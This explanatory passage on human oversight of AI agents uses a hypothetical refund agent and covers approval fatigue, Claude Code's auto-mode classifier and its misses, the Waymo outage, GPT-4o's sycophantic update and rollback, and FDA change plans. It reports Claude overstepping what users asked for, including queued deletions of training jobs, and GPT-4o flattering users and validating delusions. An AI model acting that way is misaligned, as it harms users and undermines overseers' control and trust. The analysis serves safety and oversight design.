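If c is 70% and w is 5%, more than 6.7% (about one in 15) of the cases in the queue must be wrong. The share is 12% in the flagged queue and 1% among all requests.

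The 5% is probably too high for a queue of mostly easy cases. If reviewers checked all 10,000 requests and overturned only 0.5% of the sound decisions, about 80 errors would remain, the same as with the flagged queue but for 20 times the work. The table also counts every error equally, but one €5,000 payment to a fraudster may cost more than 17 mistaken refusals that customers can appeal.

In the flagged queue, the company would gain more from reducing wrong reversals than from improving the catch rate. Reducing wrong reversals from 5% to 1% would leave 62 errors, while raising the catch rate from 70% to 90% would leave 68. The company could reduce wrong reversals by requiring a second reviewer to agree before anyone overturns the agent. This would add 64 second reviews, which would take about four hours. If the second reviewer has the same skill and makes independent mistakes, about 72 errors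 would remain. But two people who look at the same misleading document will often make the same mistake, so the real gain would be smaller.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding goals for oversight. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person has to notice when an output is wrong. In synergy, the person must also leave sound outputs alone, so that person and AI together do better than either would alone. A company that counts only the errors its reviewers catch will not notice when they fail at synergy, for example by overriding sound outputs.

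### Errors that nobody flags

The 40 unflagged errors are hard to find because the agent assigns them a high probability of being correct. Suppose one courier records the day it printed the label as the day of delivery. A customer who returns a parcel 28 days after receiving it appears to have taken 32, and the agent refuses. Its arithmetic is correct, it gives the refusal a high probability, it would give the same answer ten times out of ten, and no document is missing. Lowering the threshold for flagging would send reviewers many more correctly decided cases before it reached this one, and a reviewer who relied on the same database would approve the refusal anyway.

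Complaints reveal only some of these cases, because a customer whom the agent wrongly refuses may appeal, but someone who receives money by mistake has no reason to complain.

A random sample of the unflagged cases can find both kinds. One extra reviewer could check 90 a day, or 2,700 a month, which would contain about 11 errors. If she recognised all of them, the company could estimate that between about 20 and 70 unflagged errors happen each day. The sample would correct few individual cases, but if five of the 11 errors involve the same courier, the company has found a fault that its flags would never have shown. For this to work, she has to check sources outside the agent's own data, such as the courier's tracking page.

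### Approval fatigue among users of coding agents

The company might still prefer to require approval for every action, trusting careful staff to make this work. Coding agents offer some evidence on this, because their users often have to approve dozens of actions in a session. In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

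Anthropic suspects approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, but the approval rate alone can't establish this. A perfect reviewer of the refund agent would approve 99% of its decisions, because 99% are right. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work, so they evidently weren't approving everything by reflex, though a plan contains more to disagree with than a single routine command.

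An experiment by Anthropic provides stronger evidence. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, and partway through each session the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful.

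Many users turn off some or all permission requests. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run certain shell commands without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. A company that counts its approval steps without checking whether staff have bypassed them will overestimate its protection.

Experienced users also interrupt more. Blockchain News reported figures from an earlier Anthropic study, in which new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. New users interrupted in about 5% of turns and experienced ones in about 9%. This looks like a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Part of the change may come from users adjusting the default setting, manual approval, as they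 get to know the product, as the study notes in the reprint by The Greek Courier, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The interruption rate also doesn't measure whether users stopped the agent at the right moments.

### Screening actions automatically

Anthropic lets software do most of the approving in Claude Code's "auto mode", which it made the default for new sessions on several of its plans in August 2026. Actions such as reading a file or editing one inside the project go ahead without a check. A classifier, in this case a language model, allows or blocks riskier actions.

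The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, so in a test on 10,000 real actions it blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. The second reasons at more length about whatever the first blocked, which reduced the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4%. But the two stages together missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, while the first stage alone missed about 7%.

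When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes to the user. Users therefore review the cases where the agent is repeatedly blocked, instead of every command.

In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers stopped only six that it had missed, so adding their decisions to the classifier's would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. That comparison is weaker, because a model graded the harm and people who choose auto mode may do different work.

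All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product. They support replacing routine requests that nobody reads with an automatic check, but they don't show that the check is better than an attentive expert. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, someone who asks the agent to "clean up" a set of code changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

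The refund company could use a similar check for actions that look suspicious in themselves, such as paying a new bank account or splitting one refund into several. It would help less with ordinary mistakes, because a wrong refund of €40, unlike a command to delete a database, doesn't look dangerous. To tell it from a correct refund, the checking software would need the receipts, dates and messages, and it might misread them in the same way as the agent.

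### How oversight wears down the overseer

A tired reviewer may be attentive again after a night's rest, but reviewers can also gradually lose the ability to do the job, a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 in *Ironies of Automation*. The more work a machine does, the less its operators practise that work and the less they know about what is going on. Yet they have to take over when the machine fails, often in an unusual and difficult situation. A further irony is that a company installs a machine because it does the job better than a person, then asks a person to judge whether it is doing the job well.

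A reviewer who used to decide dozens of refund requests a day on her own would have learned to spot forged receipts. After a year of confirming the agent's decisions, she may be slower to spot them, and a colleague who joined last month may never have learned how. If the agent breaks down, both have to decide cases without it.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this argument to AI agents. Good oversight requires attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the work, and they argue that long use of automation weakens all three. Agents also produce plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and users are busy with their own work, so they take shortcuts. In research the paper cites, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its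 tests.

Poor reviewing could then affect the agent too, because developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate their systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever has a fluent explanation, training on their approvals rewards fluent explanations, even if nobody intends it. The next version's output is then easier to approve but no more accurate, and reviewers examine it even less closely. The refund company would run the same risk if it trained its agent on a year of approvals without checking how many were right.

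The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others. In Anthropic's experiment, attention fell within a session, which is fatigue and might pass with rest. As evidence of a lasting loss of ability, the paper cites research in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker connections between brain regions, but writing an essay is a different task from overseeing an agent. Much of the evidence about agents comes from developers describing their own boredom and distance from the code. The training loop is a plausible prediction that the paper does not test.

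Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise steps in a plan that is already running. This explains why overseeing an agent is harder, but people may still get better at it. The higher interruption rate among experienced users is consistent with either view. To settle the question, somebody would have to follow overseers for months and compare those who regularly work without AI with those who don't.

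They propose remedies including breaks, rotation between tasks and regular work without the AI. They would also remove output targets that reward quick approval, and bar anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it. Regular unassisted work might be feasible for the refund company. Its six reviewers have 36 productive hours a day and need 33.3 for the flagged cases. If a case takes eight minutes without the agent's answer, each reviewer could decide six a day that way, which would add 2.4 hours to the team's workload. The team would then have almost no spare time if the number of flags rose.

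### Robotaxis and the San Francisco power cut

Waymo, which runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States, had a day like that in December 2025. Its cars drive themselves but can request advice from remote staff in ambiguous situations. About half of these staff are in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo's *Advice, not control* reports that about 70 were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one person for every 43 cars. That ratio can work only while few cars need help at once.

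On Saturday, December 20, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go, and they wait for the answer. In a filing to California's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) states that the cars had no notable trouble with dark lights for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above the usual number and answers took longer. Some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

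Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company had introduced these requests as a precaution when it had far fewer cars. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. The 829 cars that spent time in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, staff had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that ordinary traffic caused some of the stops, so the total overstates the effect of the delayed answers.

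San Francisco's transport agency identified 42 incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday (*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency*, 2026). One ambulance that encountered a disabled Waymo car arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent most of the time on hold, including most of a 53-minute call. The agency cautions that it can't always separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, and that busy staff probably left many incidents unrecorded.

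Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and apparently no fault in the cars' software. The requests came close together because they had the same cause. Suppose a team can answer 20 requests a minute and usually gets 10. If a power cut raises this to 30, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask waits 15 minutes. If requests then fall back to 10 a minute, the team needs another half hour to clear the backlog.

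Answering requests one by one can also be the wrong approach. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Staff might have had to move certain cars first, which is difficult if they handle each car separately. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a whole region as having a power cut, so that every car there has the same information and needs to ask less often.

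This form of assistance depends on a car detecting that it needs help, so a car that misjudges an intersection with high confidence won't request it. The helpers can also make mistakes. All seven companies that Senator Edward Markey questioned said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but according to his office, a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on this.

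At the refund company, a postal strike might raise the number of flagged cases from 500 to 700 a day. The reviewers can handle 540, so the backlog would grow by 160 a day and reach 800 after five days. If a gate holds flagged cases until someone reviews them, those customers wait for their money. If the agent's decision takes effect after a fixed time, the cases go through without review. The company should choose between these outcomes beforehand, perhaps by letting small refunds through and holding large ones. It should also have an alert for when many flags share a cause, so that the settings team can extend the return period once for the affected region instead of leaving reviewers to correct 200 refusals.

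### What a reviewer needs to see

For a single refund, the reviewer needs the customer's request in their own words, the receipt and delivery record, and the rule the agent applied. Each fact the agent used should link to its source, so she can see whether "delivered on 3 May" comes from the courier or the order database. The screen should also give a specific reason for the flag, such as "the receipt and the order show different amounts" rather than "low confidence", so she knows where to look.

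Herrmann makes a similar point about the parking car about to roll onto the soil around a tree. The driver should be able to find out whether a camera is dirty or the software has misread a clear picture, because the remedies differ. He wants the screen to show selected parts of the process, suggest possible interventions, and make them quick to start, end and revise. No trials have tested these requirements or the rest of his scheme.

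A persuasive explanation from the agent can hide a bad decision. Anthropic found that its classifier was worse at spotting actions that went too far when it was given the agent's messages and the results of its tools. When it was given only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic chose to give it the user's messages and the actions. People may respond differently from a classifier, but the result is a reason to show reviewers the request and the evidence first, with the agent's explanation available on demand.

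Some screens let experts correct the explanation as well as the answer. *Explanation-Driven Interventions for Artificial Intelligence Model Customization* (Esposito, Calvano and colleagues, 2025) describes one for doctors who examine cells from the nose under a microscope. The system sorts each cell into one of nine types and gives its reasons. A doctor can choose a different type, rewrite the reasons, or do both, and the system uses these changes to adapt the model. The designers have yet to test the screen with users. Because correcting a single cell can also change the model, a tired doctor's mistake could affect later patients. A screen like this should tell the doctor whether a correction applies only to one sample or will also change the model.

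### Limits on alarms

Reviewers can work through a queue at their own pace, but operators must attend to an alarm at once. Process plants such as refineries have long had to limit how many alarms an operator receives. Their alarm standard, ISA-18.2, treats an average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes as acceptable and about two as the most manageable. More than ten in ten minutes counts as a flood. In the 11 minutes before an explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms.

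With 43 cars per staff member, one request every ten minutes to each staff member would mean that each car sent a request about once every seven hours. The comparison is loose, because confirming that a car may cross takes less time than diagnosing a refinery fault, but it shows that such a team can handle few requests per car if each needs careful thought.

For the refund company, these limits matter most to the settings team. If 200 cases fail because one courier's data feed has stopped, the team should get one alarm that lists the 200 cases. An alarm should always mean that somebody has to act now. If nobody would do anything about a slightly longer queue, its length can stay on the screen without a sound or a flashing light. The team should put changes that need attention this week in a daily report.

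### Showing the evidence before the answer

People who see a recommendation before deciding are more likely to agree with it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest that reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's. This also records how often reviewer and agent disagree.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to make choices about the nutrients in meals with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. As a group, people using these designs accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who were simply shown the suggestion and an explanation. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. A company that chooses its screens based on what reviewers like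 could therefore end up with a less safe one.

Having reviewers decide before they see the agent's answer also takes longer, and it works only if they have enough evidence to form a view. At the refund company, it suits large payments and the random sample, where the purpose is to get an independent judgement. For the other flagged cases, the screen could show the receipt and delivery record immediately and reveal the agent's answer once the reviewer has opened them. This is a weaker safeguard, because she might open a document without reading it.

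### Previewing an action and returning to normal

An approval request often describes the agent's action in technical terms and leaves the person to work out the consequences. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes on about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. A classifier flagged the commands before they ran. A person who saw only the text of the commands might not have realised how much work they would destroy. A preview could show which jobs would be affected, who owns them and whether they could be restored.

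Anthropic now gives its classifier some of this context. When a command could discard unsaved changes to code, the classifier is shown what those changes are. Before an upload, it checks whether the destination is public or private. These facts would help a human reviewer just as much. For a refund, the screen could show the amount, the receiving account, the customer's total refunds that month and the deadline for recalling the payment. But a preview can't reveal errors in its data, such as a wrong delivery date entered by the courier.

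Related actions are often easier to judge together. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the reviewer all the changes at once. Ten refunds to ten names may each look normal, but in one list the reviewer can see that they all go to the same bank account. The agent must hold the payments until she approves the list, or the money will be gone before she sees the pattern.

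After an intervention, everyone needs to know when the system is back to normal. Herrmann's timed button for the truck's brake assistant would also signal when the assistant was on again. At the refund company, an exception for a postal strike should appear on every reviewer's screen with its region, its end date and the name of the person who set it. When it expires, the screen should show that the usual 30-day limit applies again. Otherwise, one reviewer may keep accepting late parcels while another refuses them.

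The display has to show the system's actual state, which may differ from what someone ordered. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a light on the control panel went out when the system signalled a valve to close. Operators took this to mean the valve had closed, but it was stuck open and the reactor was losing coolant. A milder mismatch occurred in San Francisco. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm, but many cars were still on the streets between 6 and 8 pm, when SFMTA received the most incident reports. A panel that showed only "service suspended" would have been accurate but misleading, because operators also needed to see how many cars were still on the road and which of them were blocking traffic.

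## Testing, releasing and rolling back a change

Suppose the refund company tries to fix the postmark fault by adding a sentence to the system prompt, saying that the courier's collection date counts when a parcel has no postmark. The sentence can be written in a minute, but testing whether it corrects the wrong refusals without causing other errors takes days.

### From a stated fault to a release

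| Step | Who decides | What should block the release |
|---|---|---|
| State the fault | The settings team, with the reviewers who found it | Nobody can say what the right decision would have been |
| Write a test that shows it | The settings team, after reviewers confirm the right answers | The current version passes the test |
| Make the change | The engineer responsible | The new version still fails the test |
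| Rerun the old tests | Someone who didn't write the change | Errors in cases that the current version gets right |
| Release in stages | One named release manager | A tester's warning that nobody has looked into, or a rollback that nobody has tried out |
| Watch | Reviewers and the settings team | A serious error, or more errors than the limit set beforehand |
| Keep or roll back | The release manager | Too few checked cases to tell |

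A complaint such as "the agent refuses too many people" is too vague to test until the team narrows it to something like "the agent refuses returns that customers posted in time but that arrived late." The team could then collect 200 past requests: 100 for parcels posted in time that arrived late, 50 for parcels posted too late and 50 for parcels sent by courier. Reviewers would agree on the right answer to each. If the current version doesn't fail on most of the first group, the test doesn't show the fault. The other two groups are needed because an agent that paid everybody would pass a test made up only of wrongly refused requests. The team should also run each request several times, since a model can answer the same request differently.

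The team then runs the old tests, say 5,000 past requests of all kinds. The new version makes fewer errors overall, 40 compared with the current version's 50. But a case-by-case comparison shows that it corrected 30 old errors and made 20 new ones, all involving a courier that doesn't record collection dates. The team should reword the sentence and rerun both sets of tests.

The operator should set its limits before it sees any results, because people easily accept a number they already have. The procedure also can't protect against changes that skip it, such as the unauthorised prompt changes at xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok.

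### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had most of these steps in place when it released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean a model's tendency to please the user. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

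OpenAI's engineers usually test many small adjustments separately, then combine them into one model. They first train it on examples of good answers. The model then writes its own answers, which are scored using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The choice and weighting of these signals affect how the finished model behaves.

The April update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data, among others. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

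As a made-up example, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, and each of two changes shifts the balance 0.2 points towards flattery. Either change alone leaves the honest answer 0.1 points ahead, so testing the changes separately would find nothing wrong. Together, they put the flattering answer 0.1 points ahead, and training then favours it.

OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users got the new version while the rest kept the old one. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who had tried it seemed to like it.

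OpenAI and the press differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises the newspaper's account: the team responsible for the model's tone found it too sycophantic and warned against the release, but managers approved it because people in the A/B tests came back more often. If that is right, OpenAI overruled a specific and correct objection, which is harder to excuse than overlooking a vague feeling.

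The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. Staff watched usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday, they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

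About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of the replies that users reported. One person told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and it answered that it was proud of them. Such reports don't show how common these replies were, but they explain why OpenAI came to treat a change of tone as a safety matter.

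### What the measurements could not see

None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Yet its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, had a rule against sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk for some time. A table matching each rule in the Model Spec to its test would have shown that this rule had none.

The A/B tests could not fill this gap because they relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as the new reward. Training had pushed the model towards answers that people like at first sight, and the tests then measured whether people liked its answers. Similarly, a refund agent that paid every claim would do very well in a customer satisfaction survey.

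OpenAI also concluded that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. A person may enjoy praise for a bad business plan and regret the plan months later, but the feedback data won't include that regret. Average ratings also hide rare cases. If one conversation in 1,000 involves someone in a crisis, a dangerous answer to that person hardly changes the average, even if they give it a thumbs-down.

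In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's account, the programmer Willison (2025) says OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers. That is a fair judgement of this release, but testers will sometimes dislike a new version merely because it is unfamiliar, so a company that drops every version that feels wrong to somebody will also drop good ones. A workable rule is to hold the release until the testers have collected examples of what bothers them and someone has turned these into a test. For GPT-4o, even a few dozen flattering replies to bad ideas would have given OpenAI something to measure before April 24.

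### What OpenAI promised and what followed

OpenAI promised to block a launch over behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the metrics looked good. It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy to its evaluations and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

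At the end of July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and hadn't arranged for anyone independent to verify them. It was also unclear who had approved the April release and what results a model needed to pass.

A week later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy on a fixed set of test messages and its successor, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052 (lower is better). OpenAI had rated answers to realistic conversations and used the ratings as a reward in training. In early A/B tests on real conversations, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% among paying users.

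OpenAI began to measure sycophancy and train against it. But the figures come from OpenAI itself, and a model trained to get a low sycophancy score will tend to get one, much as the April model got good ratings from users. The fall in sycophancy in real conversations is better evidence than the fixed test, as long as the grading method can also recognise subtler flattery.

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reported new evaluations for sensitive conversations, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot. More than 170 mental health experts had helped, and OpenAI claimed that answers falling short of its standards had dropped by 65% to 80%. These documents don't show whether testers can now stop a release that has good metrics. A system card describes a model that OpenAI decided to launch, so it can't show how often an objection prevented a launch.

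### How long a small release has to run

In a staged release, a small share of users gets the new version first. If the refund company starts with 5% of its traffic, the new version handles 500 requests a day. Suppose it has a fault that appears once in 1,000 requests. The chance of at least one appearance in n requests is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

The chance of seeing the fault at least once in 500 requests is 39%, so the first day will probably pass without any sign of it. The company needs about 2,995 requests for a 95% chance, which takes six days.

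| Share of traffic | Requests a day | Chance that the fault appears on day one | Time needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 10% | 30 days |
| 5% | 500 | 39% | 6 days |
| 25% | 2,500 | 92% | 29 hours |
| 100% | 10,000 | over 99.9% | 7 hours |

Every row assumes that someone recognises the fault on sight and stops the release immediately. On that assumption, the full release may look best, since it reveals the fault within hours and about three customers are affected in every row, because 2,995 requests contain about three faults however quickly they come in. Staging limits the damage done while people are still working out that something is wrong. If that takes two more days, a full release produces another 20 wrong decisions in that time, and a 5% release produces one.

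Recognising faulty decisions is usually the harder part. If staff notice only one in ten of them, the company needs about 29,960 requests for a 95% chance of noticing at least one, which takes 60 days at a 5% rollout. If they notice none, waiting longer doesn't help. OpenAI's small test group tried the sycophantic model before its release and rated it favourably.

Complaints also arrive late. A customer whom the agent wrongly refuses on Monday may not complain until a week later, after a six-day stage has ended. The calculation also treats requests as random draws. A fault that affects only Christmas presents won't appear in March, and a stage limited to the company's own staff could miss problems that affect people with poor English.

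A rise in ordinary errors is harder to spot than a new kind of error, because the current version makes ordinary errors too. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 of the new version's decisions against the evidence. They should find about 10 errors if the error rate is still 1%, and about 20 if it has doubled. Stopping the release at 16 or more errors would give a false alarm about 5% of the time and miss the doubling about 15% of the time. At four minutes each, the checks would take 67 hours, or two days for the company's six reviewers if they did nothing else.

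If the fault doesn't appear for six days, the company can be fairly confident that it affects fewer than one request in 1,000. Once the change applies to all 10,000 daily requests, that could still mean several wrong decisions a day. A sensible plan would move from 5% to 25% and then to everyone, pausing at each stage long enough for complaints to arrive. If a change could cost a customer thousands of euros, the company should check every affected decision in the first stage.

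### What a rollback cannot restore

Rolling back a change, like undoing any other control, helps only later cases. Refunds the new version paid by mistake stay paid, and customers it refused a refund may have thrown the goods away. If the agent is doing serious harm every hour, operators may have to stop it before the rollback is complete.

Many agents also keep notes between conversations. Suppose the new version has written in a customer's file that she may return goods after 60 days. After a rollback, the old version will read this note and may act on it, although it would never have written it. If the company labels each note with the version that wrote it, staff can find the bad ones later. OpenAI saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. In its account of the rollback, OpenAI didn't say whether it had removed memories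 saved while the faulty model was running.

People also adapt to a new version. A customer who reads on Monday that the postmark counts may post her parcel on the last permitted day, and after a rollback on Wednesday the old version will refuse it. The company would need its logs to find everyone who received that promise. The effects of advice are even harder to reverse. Someone who stopped taking medication with ChatGPT's approval won't necessarily start again because OpenAI restored an earlier model. Georgetown Law asks how, if at all, OpenAI told users that they had received answers it now considered a safety concern.

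Sometimes the old version no longer works. If the company rents its model, the provider may have retired it. Or someone may have replaced the "delivery date" field in the order database with two new ones, so the old prompt asks for a field that no longer exists. The team therefore needs a record of the whole working combination, including the prompt, model version, filters, thresholds and tool settings, and it should restore that combination on a test system before each release. It should also keep the old database field until it has decided to keep the new version.

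A rollback removes the good changes along with the bad if the company released them together. It also brings back the old version's faults. The Decoder reports that OpenAI returned to the March version of ChatGPT, which was itself sycophantic. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes an early sign of trouble that same month, when OpenAI's leaders began to get puzzling emails from people who were having incredible conversations with the chatbot. The rollback removed the worst of the problem, but OpenAI still had to train the rest out of later models. According to OpenAI's system card, changing the system prompt is easy but affects a model's answers less than further training does.

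### Approving future changes in advance

OpenAI set its own standard for release and judged whether the model met it, but makers of medical devices in the United States need a regulator's permission. Regulators designed their approval process for products that stay the same, such as drugs, while developers can retrain an AI system every month. *Data over dialogue* (2025) calls this the "update problem": the regulator can approve a fixed version, which may become outdated, or one that keeps changing, which may develop new risks after approval.

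The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the agency authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without a new application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts of a plan. The first describes each planned change. The second explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it, and gives the scores a new version must reach. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together. The 2025 edition has the same structure.

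One of the agency's hypothetical examples is software that monitors patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the software and release the new version if it gives fewer false alarms and still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original. If the new version turns out to also predict emergencies before they begin, the manufacturer can't advertise this ability without a new application, because the plan contains no method for testing it.

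Several of the FDA's recommendations address the weaknesses that the GPT-4o case exposed. Manufacturers should link every change to a specific test and keep the test data away from the people who develop the model. They should compare each new version with both the last version and the original. If they checked only against the last version, ten updates could each pass while missing one more emergency in 100 than the version before, and together miss ten more in 100. If a change fails its criteria and the manufacturer can't trace the failure to a cause outside the plan, it must record the failure and leave the device as it is. The FDA also asks whether there are criteria for returning to an earlier version.

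These are recommendations, and a manufacturer may propose another approach. But once the FDA has authorised a plan, departing from it generally makes the device illegal to sell. In another of its examples, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, but has to determine the right answers by a different standard than the one in its plan. The manufacturer then needs to submit a new application, even though the plan includes the change itself.

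One argument for these plans is speed. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, warns that without them, applications could pile up while patients wait for improvements. The plans also commit the manufacturer to a standard before it knows the results, so it can't lower the standard to fit a disappointing model. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update of this kind to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the original targets for detecting the disease and ruling it out, and do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. No patient's data could appear in both training and testing.

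The main objection is that the manufacturer tests its own changes. The FDA reviews the test method in advance, but if the manufacturer later applies for something else, the agency doesn't intend to reassess whether the earlier changes were adequate. A weak test in an authorised plan could therefore let through a series of bad updates. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) argues that current guidance doesn't specify how to quantify safety over time, and proposes limits on measures such as the risk of severe losses. The FDA lets manufacturers propose their own measures and targets, which allows for differences between devices but makes the quality of each plan depend heavily on its reviewers.

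Testing is harder still when a language model does the grading. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA sets no minimum standard for such graders. It cites a review of 49 healthcare studies that used them; in 13 of those studies, no human expert checked the grading. If a manufacturer trains its device to satisfy a flawed grader and then tests it with the same grader, the device can pass for the same reason GPT-4o did.

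Advance approval also works only for changes that somebody can foresee and describe. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* says that a plan doesn't permit new uses or the unrestricted replacement of a model. Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, 28 had a plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Plans may be hard to write, or most manufacturers may not have expected to make changes that would need one. The EU AI Act has a similar exception for changes that the provider defined at the first assessment, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law doesn't specify how detailed the description must be.

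The refund company could use this idea for routine changes. Its managers might let the settings team extend the return period by up to 14 days during a postal strike, as long as the new version passes the old tests and wrong payments stay below 50 a day. The team could then make the change on the morning the strike begins. A new model, or permission to close customers' accounts, would be outside the plan and need a fresh decision.

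## Stopping a system and repairing what it did

If an agent is overpaying hundreds of customers an hour, operators have to stop it first, because they can't wait a day for a rollback as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The means of stopping it is often called a "kill switch", a phrase that can refer to at least five actions. The speeds in the table are rough orders of magnitude for ordinary commercial systems.

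| Stop | Who can do it | How fast it works | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending one agent's run | An operator at the company that uses the agent | Seconds | Other copies of the agent, and any action it has already handed to another system |
| Revoking its credentials | Whoever manages the company's accounts and access keys | Seconds to an hour or more | The agent itself, which can still use anything that needs no login |
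| Cutting its network access | The company's network or cloud administrators | Seconds to minutes | The agent inside its closed environment, and actions that other systems have accepted |
| Withdrawing a model from all customers | The model's provider | Minutes to days | Downloaded copies, and customers' software, which may switch to another model |
| Powering down hardware | Whoever owns or manages the machines | Minutes, if someone with access is available | Copies on other machines |

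### How each stop works on the refund agent

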